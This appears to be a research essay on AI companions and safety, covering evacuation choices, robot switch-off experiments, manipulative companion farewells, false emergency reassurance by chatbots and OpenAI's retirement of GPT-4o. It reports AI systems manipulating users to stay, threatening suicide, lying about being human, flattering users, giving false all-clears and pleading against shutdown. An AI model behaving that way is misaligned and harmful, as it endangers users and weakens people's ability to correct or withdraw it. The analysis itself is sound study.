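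The risk comes when home still has a connection and the destination may not. Suppose a user sees a 40% chance of having no signal at the shelter over the next two days and a 10% chance at home, so s is 0.3. Two days apart are much less serious than a permanent loss, so let B be 5 instead of 50. The right side is then 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. Under a mandatory order, with pL at 10, the user leaves. Under an earlier warning, when the danger seems lower and pL is 4, the user waits. Without a companion, the same person would leave at the earlier warning, because the right side would be only 3.

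Based on these numbers, an AI companion would probably delay evacuation at the warning stage, when the house is most likely to be online and the roads are safest. A household with a generator and satellite internet might feel better connected at home for a long time.

There is little evidence on whether people would stay in a fire or flood for an AI companion. Of the 52 emotionally engaged users whom Chen and colleagues interviewed, 33 described distress or other negative reactions when their AI was unavailable or lost its memory. Feeling distressed is very different from risking one's safety. But many of these users turned to the AI when they were upset, so they would probably want it during a night in an evacuation shelter.

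A poor connection in public shelters would affect only some evacuees. In a 2018 Chapman University survey, about 62% of Americans said they would go to friends or family if they had to evacuate, and most of those homes presumably have a connection. People with nobody to stay with are more likely to need a shelter, and some of them may be among those who rely most on an AI for company. Ordinary obstacles were far more common in the same survey, with 32% hesitating because of the cost of petrol, food and lodging, and 14% lacking transport.

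### Experiments on switching off robots

Laboratory studies give some idea of how people feel about harming a machine, although the participants were never in danger. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, asked 85 people, nearly all students, to spend about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot called Nao. The participants planned a week of activities with it and answered its questions about things like pizza and pasta. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch it off if they wanted to.

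An experimenter secretly controlled the robot, Nao, from another room. With about half the participants, the experimenter made it say, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and add that it was scared. Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Those who switched it off hesitated for an average of 10 seconds if they had heard the plea and less than 5 if they hadn't.

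Some of those who left Nao on felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were surprised, curious about what it would do next or afraid of pressing the wrong thing, so the 30% probably overstates the role of compassion. Whether the robot had joked and talked about itself or kept to the task made no significant difference to whether people switched it off. However, ten minutes of friendliness is weak evidence of how people would act after a two-year relationship.

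Participants also lost nothing by leaving Nao on, and nobody objected. Horstmann and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people behaved differently when an instructor told them what to do. One repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study with a robot in place of the person receiving electric shocks. Every participant went up to the maximum 450 volts, compared with 40% in the corresponding study with a human. In another, every participant obeyed an instruction to smash a small robot with a hammer. A firefighter telling someone to leave is more like that instructor than like a voice offering a free choice.

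Instructions to evacuate may not persuade everyone to leave. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) studied people who received a request from a robot that conflicted with a human's instruction. Those with more positive attitudes to robots were more likely to go along with a robot's request to stay on, according to a summary in *It was Tragic* (2025) by Oberlender and Erel.

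Oberlender and Erel's experiment used an industrial robotic arm with no face or voice. Forty students sorted screws for about two minutes while the arm moved as if it were watching, and then they turned it off. When the motors all stopped at once, as they normally do, most students described the arm as if it had died. When it folded slowly inwards first, most said it had gone to sleep. Owners who have to carry a robot out of the house might find a sudden shutdown harder to bear than a gradual one, even if they know the robot can start again.

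*Reluctance to Harm AI* describes an experiment in which participants could gain money by harming an AI, which responded with long, vivid descriptions of pain and pleas to stop. On average, they harmed it in 1.8 of 3 rounds and gave up the money in the rest. Most still maintained that an AI cannot really feel or suffer. People can therefore be reluctant to harm an AI without a settled belief that it has feelings, but giving up some money is a much smaller sacrifice than staying in a fire.

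Only one of these lines of research had people choose between a robot and human lives. Sari Nijssen, Markus Paulus and their colleagues asked people whether they would put one individual (a human, a humanoid robot or an obvious machine) at risk to save a group of injured people. According to *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), a press release from Paulus's university, LMU Munich, participants were less willing to sacrifice a robot when a story had given it thoughts and feelings, and many would then rather have sacrificed the injured humans. The Outline called the headline an overstatement. The dilemma was also hypothetical, as in the pet surveys where most owners said they would defy an evacuation order.

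The injured people in the dilemma were also strangers. In *A 'sweet' robot?*, Nijssen told IO+ that adults tend to favour saving a robot that looks human, but that a human appearance made them distrustful when their own lives were at stake. Her dilemmas are therefore weaker evidence of whether someone would leave their own house.

### What an owner owes an animal

An animal left behind can burn, drown or starve. Chadwin's *We're neglecting pets in disasters* reports that people left about 250,000 pets behind during Hurricane Katrina and that up to 150,000 pets died. An owner who refuses to leave without a dog may rely on it for comfort, and may also think they have a duty to an animal that depends on them. Someone could think that choice is mistaken and still respect the reason for it.

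In the choice model, B therefore consists of what the owner would lose and what they think they owe. For an AI companion, the first can be large, but the second depends on whether the AI has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake.

People who build AI disagree about its moral status. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it is highly uncertain whether they have any, but in October 2026 it announced a ban on sustained, needless cruelty to them. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer (*Can AI 'feel' pain?*, Business Standard, October 2026). The ban set off an argument online (*Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans*, Novak, 2026). Musk wrote that cruelty to "something that believes it is experiencing pain is not ok". Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, doubted that language models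 are conscious.

Whether an AI companion can be wronged would make little difference to most users under an evacuation order. The fire can't reach the server, and the model isn't working on the user's conversation between messages, so nobody is waiting alone in the house. A duty to stay could arise only if the fire would destroy the only copy of the AI and destroying it would wrong the AI.

A user's beliefs about an AI can still affect what they do. In Chen and colleagues' interviews, 21 of the 52 users spoke of the AI as having its own consciousness, and 14 acknowledged that it was a program. Five felt guilty when they neglected it. Someone convinced that a robot will suffer in the fire has the same motive as a dog owner, whether or not the belief is true. When time is short, a rescuer would do better to help carry the robot than to argue about whether it is conscious.

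### A companion that makes leaving easier

A companion on a phone can travel with its user, which might make leaving easier. It can keep someone company in traffic or talk them through a night in a strange place, and in the model this lowers C, the ordinary cost of leaving. Bansal and colleagues found that pet owners were more willing than others to evacuate when they saw a high risk. This is a partial precedent, but it is still an inference that AI companions would make people more willing to leave.

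Some home robots already relay emergency information. Japan's Cabinet Secretariat features one, BOCCO emo, in its examples of disaster preparedness. Families use it to get weather forecasts and to exchange messages with small children and with older relatives who live elsewhere. In a disaster, it can deliver warnings and let relatives check that someone is safe. The idea is that people will stay calmer with a device they use every day than with one they keep only for emergencies. Nobody has yet shown that its owners evacuate earlier.

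In *Impact of a Non-Verbal AI Communication Robot on Care Staff*, Haba, Miyashita and colleagues studied whether another robot, LOVOT, could improve the wellbeing of staff at a Japanese care facility after the 2024 Noto Peninsula earthquake. Comforting people who are already safe is a different task from helping them evacuate.

Older people would be the obvious group to study. *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) reports that companion robots are becoming more common among them, and that some US states subsidise the robots through public health programmes. But a warning helps only people who can leave. Fortune's *3 big reasons people defy hurricane evacuation orders and stay behind* (2024) cites a study of 291 long-term care facilities in Florida, 81% of which kept their residents in place during the 2004 hurricane season. The facilities had too little transport and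 struggled to find anywhere to take them.

People may also trust a robot too much. In a virtual-reality experiment led by the University of California, Merced, participants were in a burning building with a robot guide. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* reports that nearly three in five followed it into danger, even after it had lost its way and admitted mistakes. With a small change, the same set-up could test whether people would stay in a fire for an AI companion. Researchers could recruit people who already have one, put what appears to be its only copy in a back room of the virtual building, and count how many go back for it.

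## What a companion says when its user needs to leave

A dog can delay its owner's departure by hiding under the bed or fighting its way out of a carrier. An AI companion can influence its user by talking. It can tell them that the fire has turned north, plead with them, reassure them, and keep answering questions while they decide whether to leave. This ability to talk is the largest difference between the two kinds of bond, and the evidence on pets doesn't cover it.

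### Where words enter the choice

In the choice model, a person leaves if pL > C + sB. An emotional appeal can raise the right side by making the bond (B) feel stronger or by convincing the user that leaving puts the relationship at risk (s). False information about the danger lowers the left side by reducing p, the chance of serious harm that the user expects to avoid by leaving.

Trust determines how much a false statement matters when officials are saying the opposite. Suppose a user averages the two estimates of p and gives the companion's a weight of w:

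p = w × (companion's estimate) + (1 − w) × (official estimate)

The table uses the same invented values as before (L = 100, C = 3, B = 50). The official estimate of p is 0.1, and s starts at 0.01 because the companion runs on a server. In the last two rows, the companion puts p at 0.02.

| What happens | pL | C + sB | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The companion stays out of it | 10 | 3.5 | Leaves |
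| A plea doubles the bond to 100 | 10 | 4 | Leaves |
| A plea convinces the user that leaving could end the relationship (s = 0.2) | 10 | 13 | Stays |
| The companion gives a false all-clear and the user hears no official warning | 2 | 3.5 | Stays |
| The user hears the warning but gives the companion nine-tenths of the weight | 2.8 | 3.5 | Stays |

Pleading alone has little effect here because s is so low. A false all-clear is more dangerous because C alone is 3, which would keep even a person who felt nothing for the chatbot at home. But if the user gave the companion and the officials equal weight, p would be 0.06 and the user would still leave.

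### Appeals to stay

The best evidence on emotional appeals concerns the end of a chat, when nobody is in danger. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share exceeded half among some of the longest chats.

The researchers then tested how six popular companion apps reply to a goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people classified them. In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) used what the researchers call emotional manipulation, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at a secret or describing physical restraint. The rates ran from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, and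 none of its replies were manipulative. The researchers call these "real farewells" in the paper's abstract, but GPT-4o played the user every time. The audit measures how the apps behave after a few messages with a new user, and a companion with two years of stored memories might behave better or worse.

To find out whether the replies keep people chatting, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a bot called Jessie for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. They could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. People who received a plain goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds on average. A reply that exploited curiosity, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", kept people for 98 seconds. The neediest reply, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", kept people for 42 seconds.

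Curiosity explained why people stayed after the hook, while anger led people to send more messages without staying much longer. Guilt did not explain why anyone stayed. In a sample of participants who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, often politely. One told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

The hook added 82 seconds. That would have made no difference in the Yuba County flood. In the Marshall Fire, it would have been about 7% of the time between the first mandatory orders and the first burning home in Superior. But Jessie's users had no reason to hurry, and someone who can smell smoke would probably not wait to hear one more thing. Guilt might also have a stronger effect in a long relationship. In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked equally well after 5 minutes of chat and after 15, but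 that is weak evidence about its effect after two years.

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, studied longer relationships. They interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion when they were 18 to 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. Several companions claimed to need care. One woman told hers every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she meant it. When a man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion wondered whether he would stop talking to it once life improved.

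In the most extreme case, a Character.AI user's companion had called her an idiot and told her to change out of a dress before a party. When she tried to end the relationship, the companion replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She did end it, but the threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

In the choice model, a suicide threat pushes s towards 1, because it presents leaving as destroying the companion. For such a threat to keep someone in a burning house, the user would also have to equate evacuating with leaving the companion. The woman was ending a relationship, whereas an evacuee with a phone can take the companion along, and most users presumably understand the difference. Another participant's experience was slightly closer to an evacuation. While she was visiting her human boyfriend in another city, her companion sent notifications asking where she was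 and why she was with someone else. She told the researchers that she did not much like it.

Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which they define as interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships, so that users act in the product's interests rather than their own. Those interests were sometimes visibly financial. One participant's AI boyfriend would block her during arguments, and she would use up her free messages winning him back until she had to pay.

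A company's intent behind any particular message is harder to show. Another user had created the character who threatened suicide, basing him on a mentally ill character from a book, so the threat may have come from that description rather than from a decision at Character.AI. Knox and colleagues hypothesise that needy behaviour could have several other causes, including training data full of jealous lovers and systems tuned to keep people chatting. The study also can't show how common any of this is, because it had 16 participants, who chose which excerpts to share.

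### False information about the danger

On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast sent a tsunami towards Hawaii. By 2:43 p.m. local time, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had issued a warning that forecast waves of 3 to 10 feet in exposed harbours (Businger, 2025). That evening Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told a user that the centre had cancelled the warning at 3:23 p.m. and added, "Hawaii is safe." The waves had not yet arrived, and the warning stayed in force until after 10:30 p.m.

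The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports that Grok repeated the error to other users and cited sources incorrectly. Four minutes after one of the false claims, it correctly told someone else that evacuations were under way, so two neighbours asking nearly the same question could have received opposite answers. People also complained about wrong safety information in the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results.

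The tsunami caused no major damage in Hawaii, and The Star does not identify anyone who stayed in danger because of Grok. Businger argues that "misaligned emergency communication," not big waves, overwhelmed the islands that day. A resident who sat in traffic for hours, then read that Hawaii had been safe all along, might draw the wrong lesson and trust Grok more next time.

Grok was answering questions on a social network, not acting as anyone's partner. But Knox and colleagues note that its maker, xAI, also put companion characters in the Grok app, and most people who use AI for company do so through general-purpose products. Someone who talks to a system at bedtime may well ask the same system about a warning.

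Official chatbots can have gaps too. The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025) found that the agency's bot could not provide information about evacuation orders and gave inconsistent answers about who issues them. A bot that gives no answer is much safer than one that gives a false all-clear, provided the user then looks elsewhere.

Chatbots have since become better at answering questions about recent news. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reporting (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). The best answered over 90% of multiple-choice questions correctly, often about events only hours old, but accuracy fell by 11% to 13% when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. Evacuees also ask in their own words, and may be asking about an order issued ten minutes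 earlier.

*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) is the closest 2026 test of advice during a warning. It began by accident, when Fadurudeen was testing a weather-preparedness assistant in Tucson, Arizona, during a flash flood warning and compared it with a version that received only the season and current conditions. That version stated that there were no active alerts, although the National Weather Service had issued two. The alerts were missing from its input, with no error message, and it treated their absence as evidence that there were none.

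He then recorded 69 situations in which US cities were under official alerts and replayed them through several versions of the assistant, all using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Version | False reassurance |
|---|---|
| No alerts in the input | 26 of 69 (37.7%) |
| No alerts, with an instruction to admit this | 31 of 69 (44.9%) |
| Alerts in the input, same plain instructions | 0 of 69 |
| Alerts in the input, full instructions | 0 of 66 |

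False reassurance here meant describing conditions as calm or free of threat. Unlike in Tucson, no reply flatly denied that an alert existed. Telling the model to admit that it could not see alerts did not help. The model admitted this in only 12 cases, and the difference between 26 and 31 could easily be due to chance.

Alerts alone did not produce good advice either. On 32 days with no alert, the version with plain instructions still reported a hazard, usually a minor one, 87.5% of the time. Adding one sentence that told the model to say so briefly when there were no alerts cut this to 31.3%. Too many false alarms could make a user stop listening, although Fadurudeen cites survey research suggesting that fears of a "cry wolf" effect may be exaggerated.

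The study is a pilot. Fadurudeen built the assistant and labelled every answer himself. He settled on his final definition after a first round of labelling, in which the full version scored 9.1% rather than zero. His cases came from four days in late October, with no extreme alerts and almost no fire weather. Still, the gap between the versions with and without alerts is too large for a few doubtful labels to explain.

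An AI companion without live alerts would have the same blind spot, because its input would contain no flood warning unless the user mentioned one. A persona written to be soothing might make this worse, though Fadurudeen did not test one.

### Trusting a companion over a warning

A false statement does little harm if the user checks it. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that people stop checking. They read 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding pure role-play. They found at least one of 14 behaviours they associate with emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations, and observable harm in 10.5%. Their idea of overreliance includes deferring important judgements to the AI, and some users did show less confidence in their own judgement. However, the 63.2% also covers behaviours such as repeatedly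 seeking support, so it doesn't measure how many users would believe a companion over a sheriff.

One of Chen and Hiniker's participants shows how such trust can develop. Feeling lonely on a trip, she sent her companion a photo of the place. It recommended a Hunan restaurant nearby, which she looked for and found. The companion then claimed to have eaten there with colleagues on a business trip. She knew it had invented the business trip, but she felt less alone. A companion that invents local knowledge could also confidently recommend a road that the fire has already crossed.

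Trust in a chatbot has already contributed to a death, though not during a disaster. Reuters reported in August 2025 on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke. He had been talking on Facebook Messenger to "Big sis Billie", a persona Meta had created. It flirted with him, assured him it was a real woman, and gave him an address and a door code in New York City. His wife tried to talk him out of going, and the police told the family they could not stop him. In March 2025 he hurried out in the dark to catch a train, fell near a car park in New Brunswick, and died of his injuries three days later.

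Wongbandue left a safe place, so his case is not a failed evacuation, but it is still relevant because a chatbot's false statements led him to take a physical risk against the advice of people who loved him. This happened without a long relationship. According to Reuters, the whole exchange ran to about a thousand words. His impairment limits how far the case applies to other people, but disaster planners already worry about older people with poor memory who live alone.

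People without any impairment can also trust a machine too much in an emergency. In 2016, Paul Robinette and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a robot lead volunteers to a meeting room, making obvious navigation mistakes for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot, now lit up as an emergency guide, pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building instead of the door they had come in through. All 26 volunteers followed it, including those who had seen it make mistakes.

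Participants in the later virtual-reality fire run by the University of California, Merced, showed the same tendency at a lower rate. Both robots had a clear role as guides, and in a real building someone would presumably have installed an emergency robot for a reason, so following them was not absurd. A companion has no such role, and its user's trust comes from months of conversation about other things. It is not known whether that trust would carry over to advice about a fire.

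### What persuasion experiments add

Even a companion with no goal of its own could be very good at changing its user's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text chats about British policy. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, moved people by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI moved them by 4.6 points more. AI also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, so the effect extends beyond survey answers.

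Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. Someone packing a car is unlikely to read 300-word messages for that long, though a person at home wondering whether to leave might.

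Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot they had built. One version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study shifted support by 21 points.

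Covert persuasion failed partly because the subject seldom came up. In the covert group, the chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never encountered it. When it did come up, the relevant sentences totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who had more of these exchanges were no more persuaded. They also rated the chatbot as more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it.

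The 21% figure can't be used to estimate how many users a companion could talk out of evacuating. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans hold firm views on it, whereas nearly everyone is firmly against dying in a fire. Changing a survey answer also carries no risk. And an evacuee hears from neighbours, police officers and relatives, while nobody in these experiments was arguing the other side.

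The 1-point result is no more reassuring, because the main obstacle to covert persuasion is finding a reason to raise the subject, and that obstacle would disappear in an evacuation. The user would bring up the fire, probably more than once, and might ask the chatbot directly whether to go.

### A companion that argues for leaving

The same abilities could help people evacuate. *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems that play a fire department operator and try to persuade residents to leave before a wildfire. Volunteers played the residents, working from short descriptions, and agreed to evacuate in about 74% of the conversations.

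One of the characters was Mary, a 77-year-old with arthritis, no way to drive and a small dog called Poppy. She agreed to leave in 15 of 24 conversations. A version of the operator that chose a new style of persuasion for each message, such as empathetic or directive, convinced her in 7 of 8, while another that copied from a general pool of past conversations convinced her in 2 of 8. These groups are tiny, but they suggest that how an AI talks to a reluctant pet owner affects whether the owner agrees to leave.

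Human operators had done better in earlier sessions with some of the same characters, succeeding 89% of the time, compared with 72% for the AI. The comparison is rough, because experimenters played the residents in those sessions, using recorded lines. Humans convinced Ross, a van driver stranded with elderly passengers, in 27 of 29 conversations, while the AI convinced him in only 9 of 18. In the choice model, Ross's obstacle was C, because he needed someone to send a vehicle. The AI argued about p instead, producing plausible sentences without making a firm arrangement.

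The volunteers risked nothing by agreeing to leave, and they were talking to a stranger. Unlike an unknown operator, a companion might already know that the user takes insulin and has a sister inland, and it could help with the packing list. It could also lower s directly by telling the user that it will still be there on the phone. None of these studies tested a companion in that role, so its benefits and dangers are both inferred.

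At least some companions already let users leave. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her Replika that she would like to get out and talk to people. It agreed that this might be good for her, but added that she always had it. Flourish gave 200 plain goodbyes, which shows that a company can build an app that doesn't press users to stay.

A polite companion would still need good information. *Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* (2026) describes a prototype that uses live fire and weather data to suggest safe routes to people with limited English, and keeps reassessing the danger. A companion with the same data could warn its user before they thought to ask. It would help someone like Mary more if it could also book a van that takes dogs.

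## Retiring an unsafe model, and coercion through a companion

A bond with an AI companion can also affect safety outside an evacuation. A company may need to withdraw a model that is harming people, and users who love the model may fight to keep it. OpenAI's attempts to retire GPT-4o are the best available test of this danger. Someone who controls a companion may also threaten to take it away unless its user obeys. The closest evidence on this kind of coercion comes from people whose violent partners threatened their pets.

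### Who gains when a model is withdrawn

A person who leaves a dog behind in a fire at least saves their own life, but much of the benefit of retiring a harmful companion model goes to people the user doesn't know, such as a teenager in another state or a man whose delusions the model would have encouraged. The user may also doubt that there is any benefit. People can often see a fire from the window, but someone who has had two years of kind conversations with a model has seen no sign that it is harmful.

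The choice model needs new terms for this. Suppose a user protests against a retirement if

sB > K + qaH

B is still the value of the bond, and s is now how much the user thinks accepting the retirement, instead of protesting, raises the chance of losing the companion. K is the effort of protesting. H is the harm to other people that the retirement would prevent, a is the weight the user gives to other people's harm, and q is how strongly the user believes the harm is real. The table again uses invented values (B = 50, K = 3, H = 100, a = 0.1).

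| What the user thinks | sB | K + qaH | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is doubtful (q = 0.2) and protest is hopeless (s = 0.01) | 0.5 | 5 | Accepts |
| The danger is doubtful and protest might work (s = 0.2) | 10 | 5 | Protests |
| The danger is real (q = 0.9) and protest might work | 10 | 12 | Accepts |

A company that gives in to a protest raises s for the next one, as OpenAI probably did when it restored GPT-4o in August 2025. Unlike a household's refusal to evacuate, which doesn't prolong the fire, a large enough protest can also keep a model running for everyone, including the people it harms.

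### GPT-4o's safety record

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and lists emotional over-reliance among the resulting safety concerns. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

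Users' preferences were part of the cause. In the last stage of training, reward signals score the model's replies, and the model becomes more likely to write the kinds that score well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reaction and released it.

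OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy beforehand. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a New York Times report that an internal team did warn about it, and that managers overrode the team because they prioritized user engagement. Both accounts could be true if the warning came from outside the hands-on testing.

After OpenAI withdrew the update, the earlier version of GPT-4o was still sycophantic, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI had trained updates to the model on millions of comparisons in which users chose between slightly different answers.

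Shortly before the model's retirement in February 2026, a California judge combined 13 lawsuits against OpenAI. They involved ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed another person. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that Florida sued in June and that eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety. They also argue that some models' flattery and imitation of human emotion show that the company worked to make users dependent.

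Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents some of the private plaintiffs, describes the combined California cases as about GPT-4o's "design and deployment". In January it had alleged that OpenAI knew from the start that the model was particularly dangerous. Plaintiffs' lawyers have an obvious interest in saying so, and a court has to decide whether a chatbot caused a person's death or the person was merely using it at the time. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), the families are now learning whether the law can hold the developer responsible.

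Case counts can't show whether GPT-4o was more dangerous than other models. The Human Line Project, a victim-support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, and most involve GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for over a year, so it would probably account for the most cases even if it were no more dangerous.

OpenAI's own tests compare models more directly. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, August 2025) reports that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies and was better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. OpenAI also admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which are probably more common among people who treat the chatbot as a companion.

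Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance (n = 507). For suicide and self-harm, the reduction was 52%. OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to go wrong, so these figures do not describe ordinary use. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also defined what counted as a good answer and had an interest in its new model doing well.

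In the same post, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It claimed 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

### Empathy and safety in three models

Many users said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, March 2026) tested this by comparing GPT-4o with two other OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, in 14 scripted conversations. Eight dealt with mental health and six with companionship, including one with a lonely retiree who was coming to depend on the AI. Each model went through every conversation five times and received the same ten user messages each time, whatever it replied. An AI judge then scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six measures.

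| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |

The newer models were better at recognising that someone was in danger but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. The gaps were larger in some conversations than on average. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o did better in a conversation about panic attacks, scoring 9.68 for advice safety against GPT-5-mini's 7.64.

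Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, so it sometimes produced strikingly perceptive replies that people remembered. This is possible, but the study is weak evidence that users were wrong. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which left little room to detect a difference. The first author's company owns the scoring platform, and no clinicians checked its scores.

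The study may also have compared the wrong models. GPT-5-mini was one of the smaller models of its generation, while most people who had paid to keep GPT-4o would have moved to larger ones. Wu notes that the newest fixed version of GPT-4o available to developers dates from November 2024, but OpenAI kept changing the one in ChatGPT. A test through the developer service might therefore have missed the version people were mourning.

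The finding on crisis detection is stronger. The gap was large in the conversations where it mattered most, and OpenAI, which had no part in the study, found a difference in the same direction in its own tests. GPT-4o probably missed some crises that its successors would have caught.

### Whether affection protects a harmful model

On 6 November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" wrote on X, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." An aligned model behaves as people intend and in their interests. The post later disappeared. Wu records it as one reason campaigners distrusted the company.

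The serious argument behind the insult is that training on users' preferences favours replies people like, and a model with a warm, agreeable manner wins their affection. When the company tries to withdraw the model, users defend it and the company hesitates. This doesn't require the model to plan anything or want to survive, because users defend it for the same qualities that training rewarded. After the protests of August 2025, OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for another six months, even though it was already saying that the replacement handled emergencies better.

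Knox and colleagues describe a related danger, the empathic shutdown problem, in which people might be unwilling to turn off a companion that they themselves believed to be dangerous. This adds to a long-standing question in AI research, whether a system would let people turn it off. They compare the problem to protecting a relative who has committed a crime. They also cite Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who looked for a lawyer for the company's LaMDA chatbot after it reportedly expressed a fear of being turned off. Google dismissed him for revealing confidential information while he was trying to protect the chatbot.

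GPT-4o fits this description only in part, because many of its defenders did not think it was dangerous. Some compared the concern about mental health to old panics over violent video games. Their q was low, whereas the empathic shutdown problem concerns people with a high q and a B that outweighs it. Better evidence of harm might change the minds of users who doubt the danger, but it would do little for those who accept the danger and still can't give up the model. A survey could separate the two groups by asking campaigners whether they would still want the model back if they were convinced it had contributed to deaths.

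### What the users said they were defending

Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April. He also credited it with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. "Getting rid of it is evil," he said. Estrella saw the model as protection, so telling him it was unsafe for other people would not have addressed his main fear.

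We can't conclude from his account that another model would have failed him that night, and Keeman and Keeman's results suggest a newer one might have noticed the danger sooner. We also can't conclude from the lawsuits that GPT-4o did more harm than good overall. A model with hundreds of millions of users could have saved some lives and contributed to the loss of others, and nobody has counted both.

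Campaigners also made arguments that did not rely on affection. Among the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% cited the lack of an equivalent replacement and 25% cited wider public values such as accessibility and equality. A third of the posts that cited users' rights gave no other reason. This suggests fair treatment was a separate complaint for some people, though others may have hidden their attachment because they expected ridicule. Of the posts that made a demand, 13% were calls to stop portraying users as addicted or deluded.

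The complaint about process has some force. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4o was harming some users but promised that paying adults would keep it, at least for the time being. Three months later, the company announced that it would retire the model. OpenAI said in the notice that few people still chose GPT-4o and that newer models had better personalities and more settings for warmth. It did not mention safety, which made it hard for users to weigh the danger. But people briefed on the decision told the Journal that, in internal meetings, officials had also cited the difficulty of containing GPT-4o's potential for harm.

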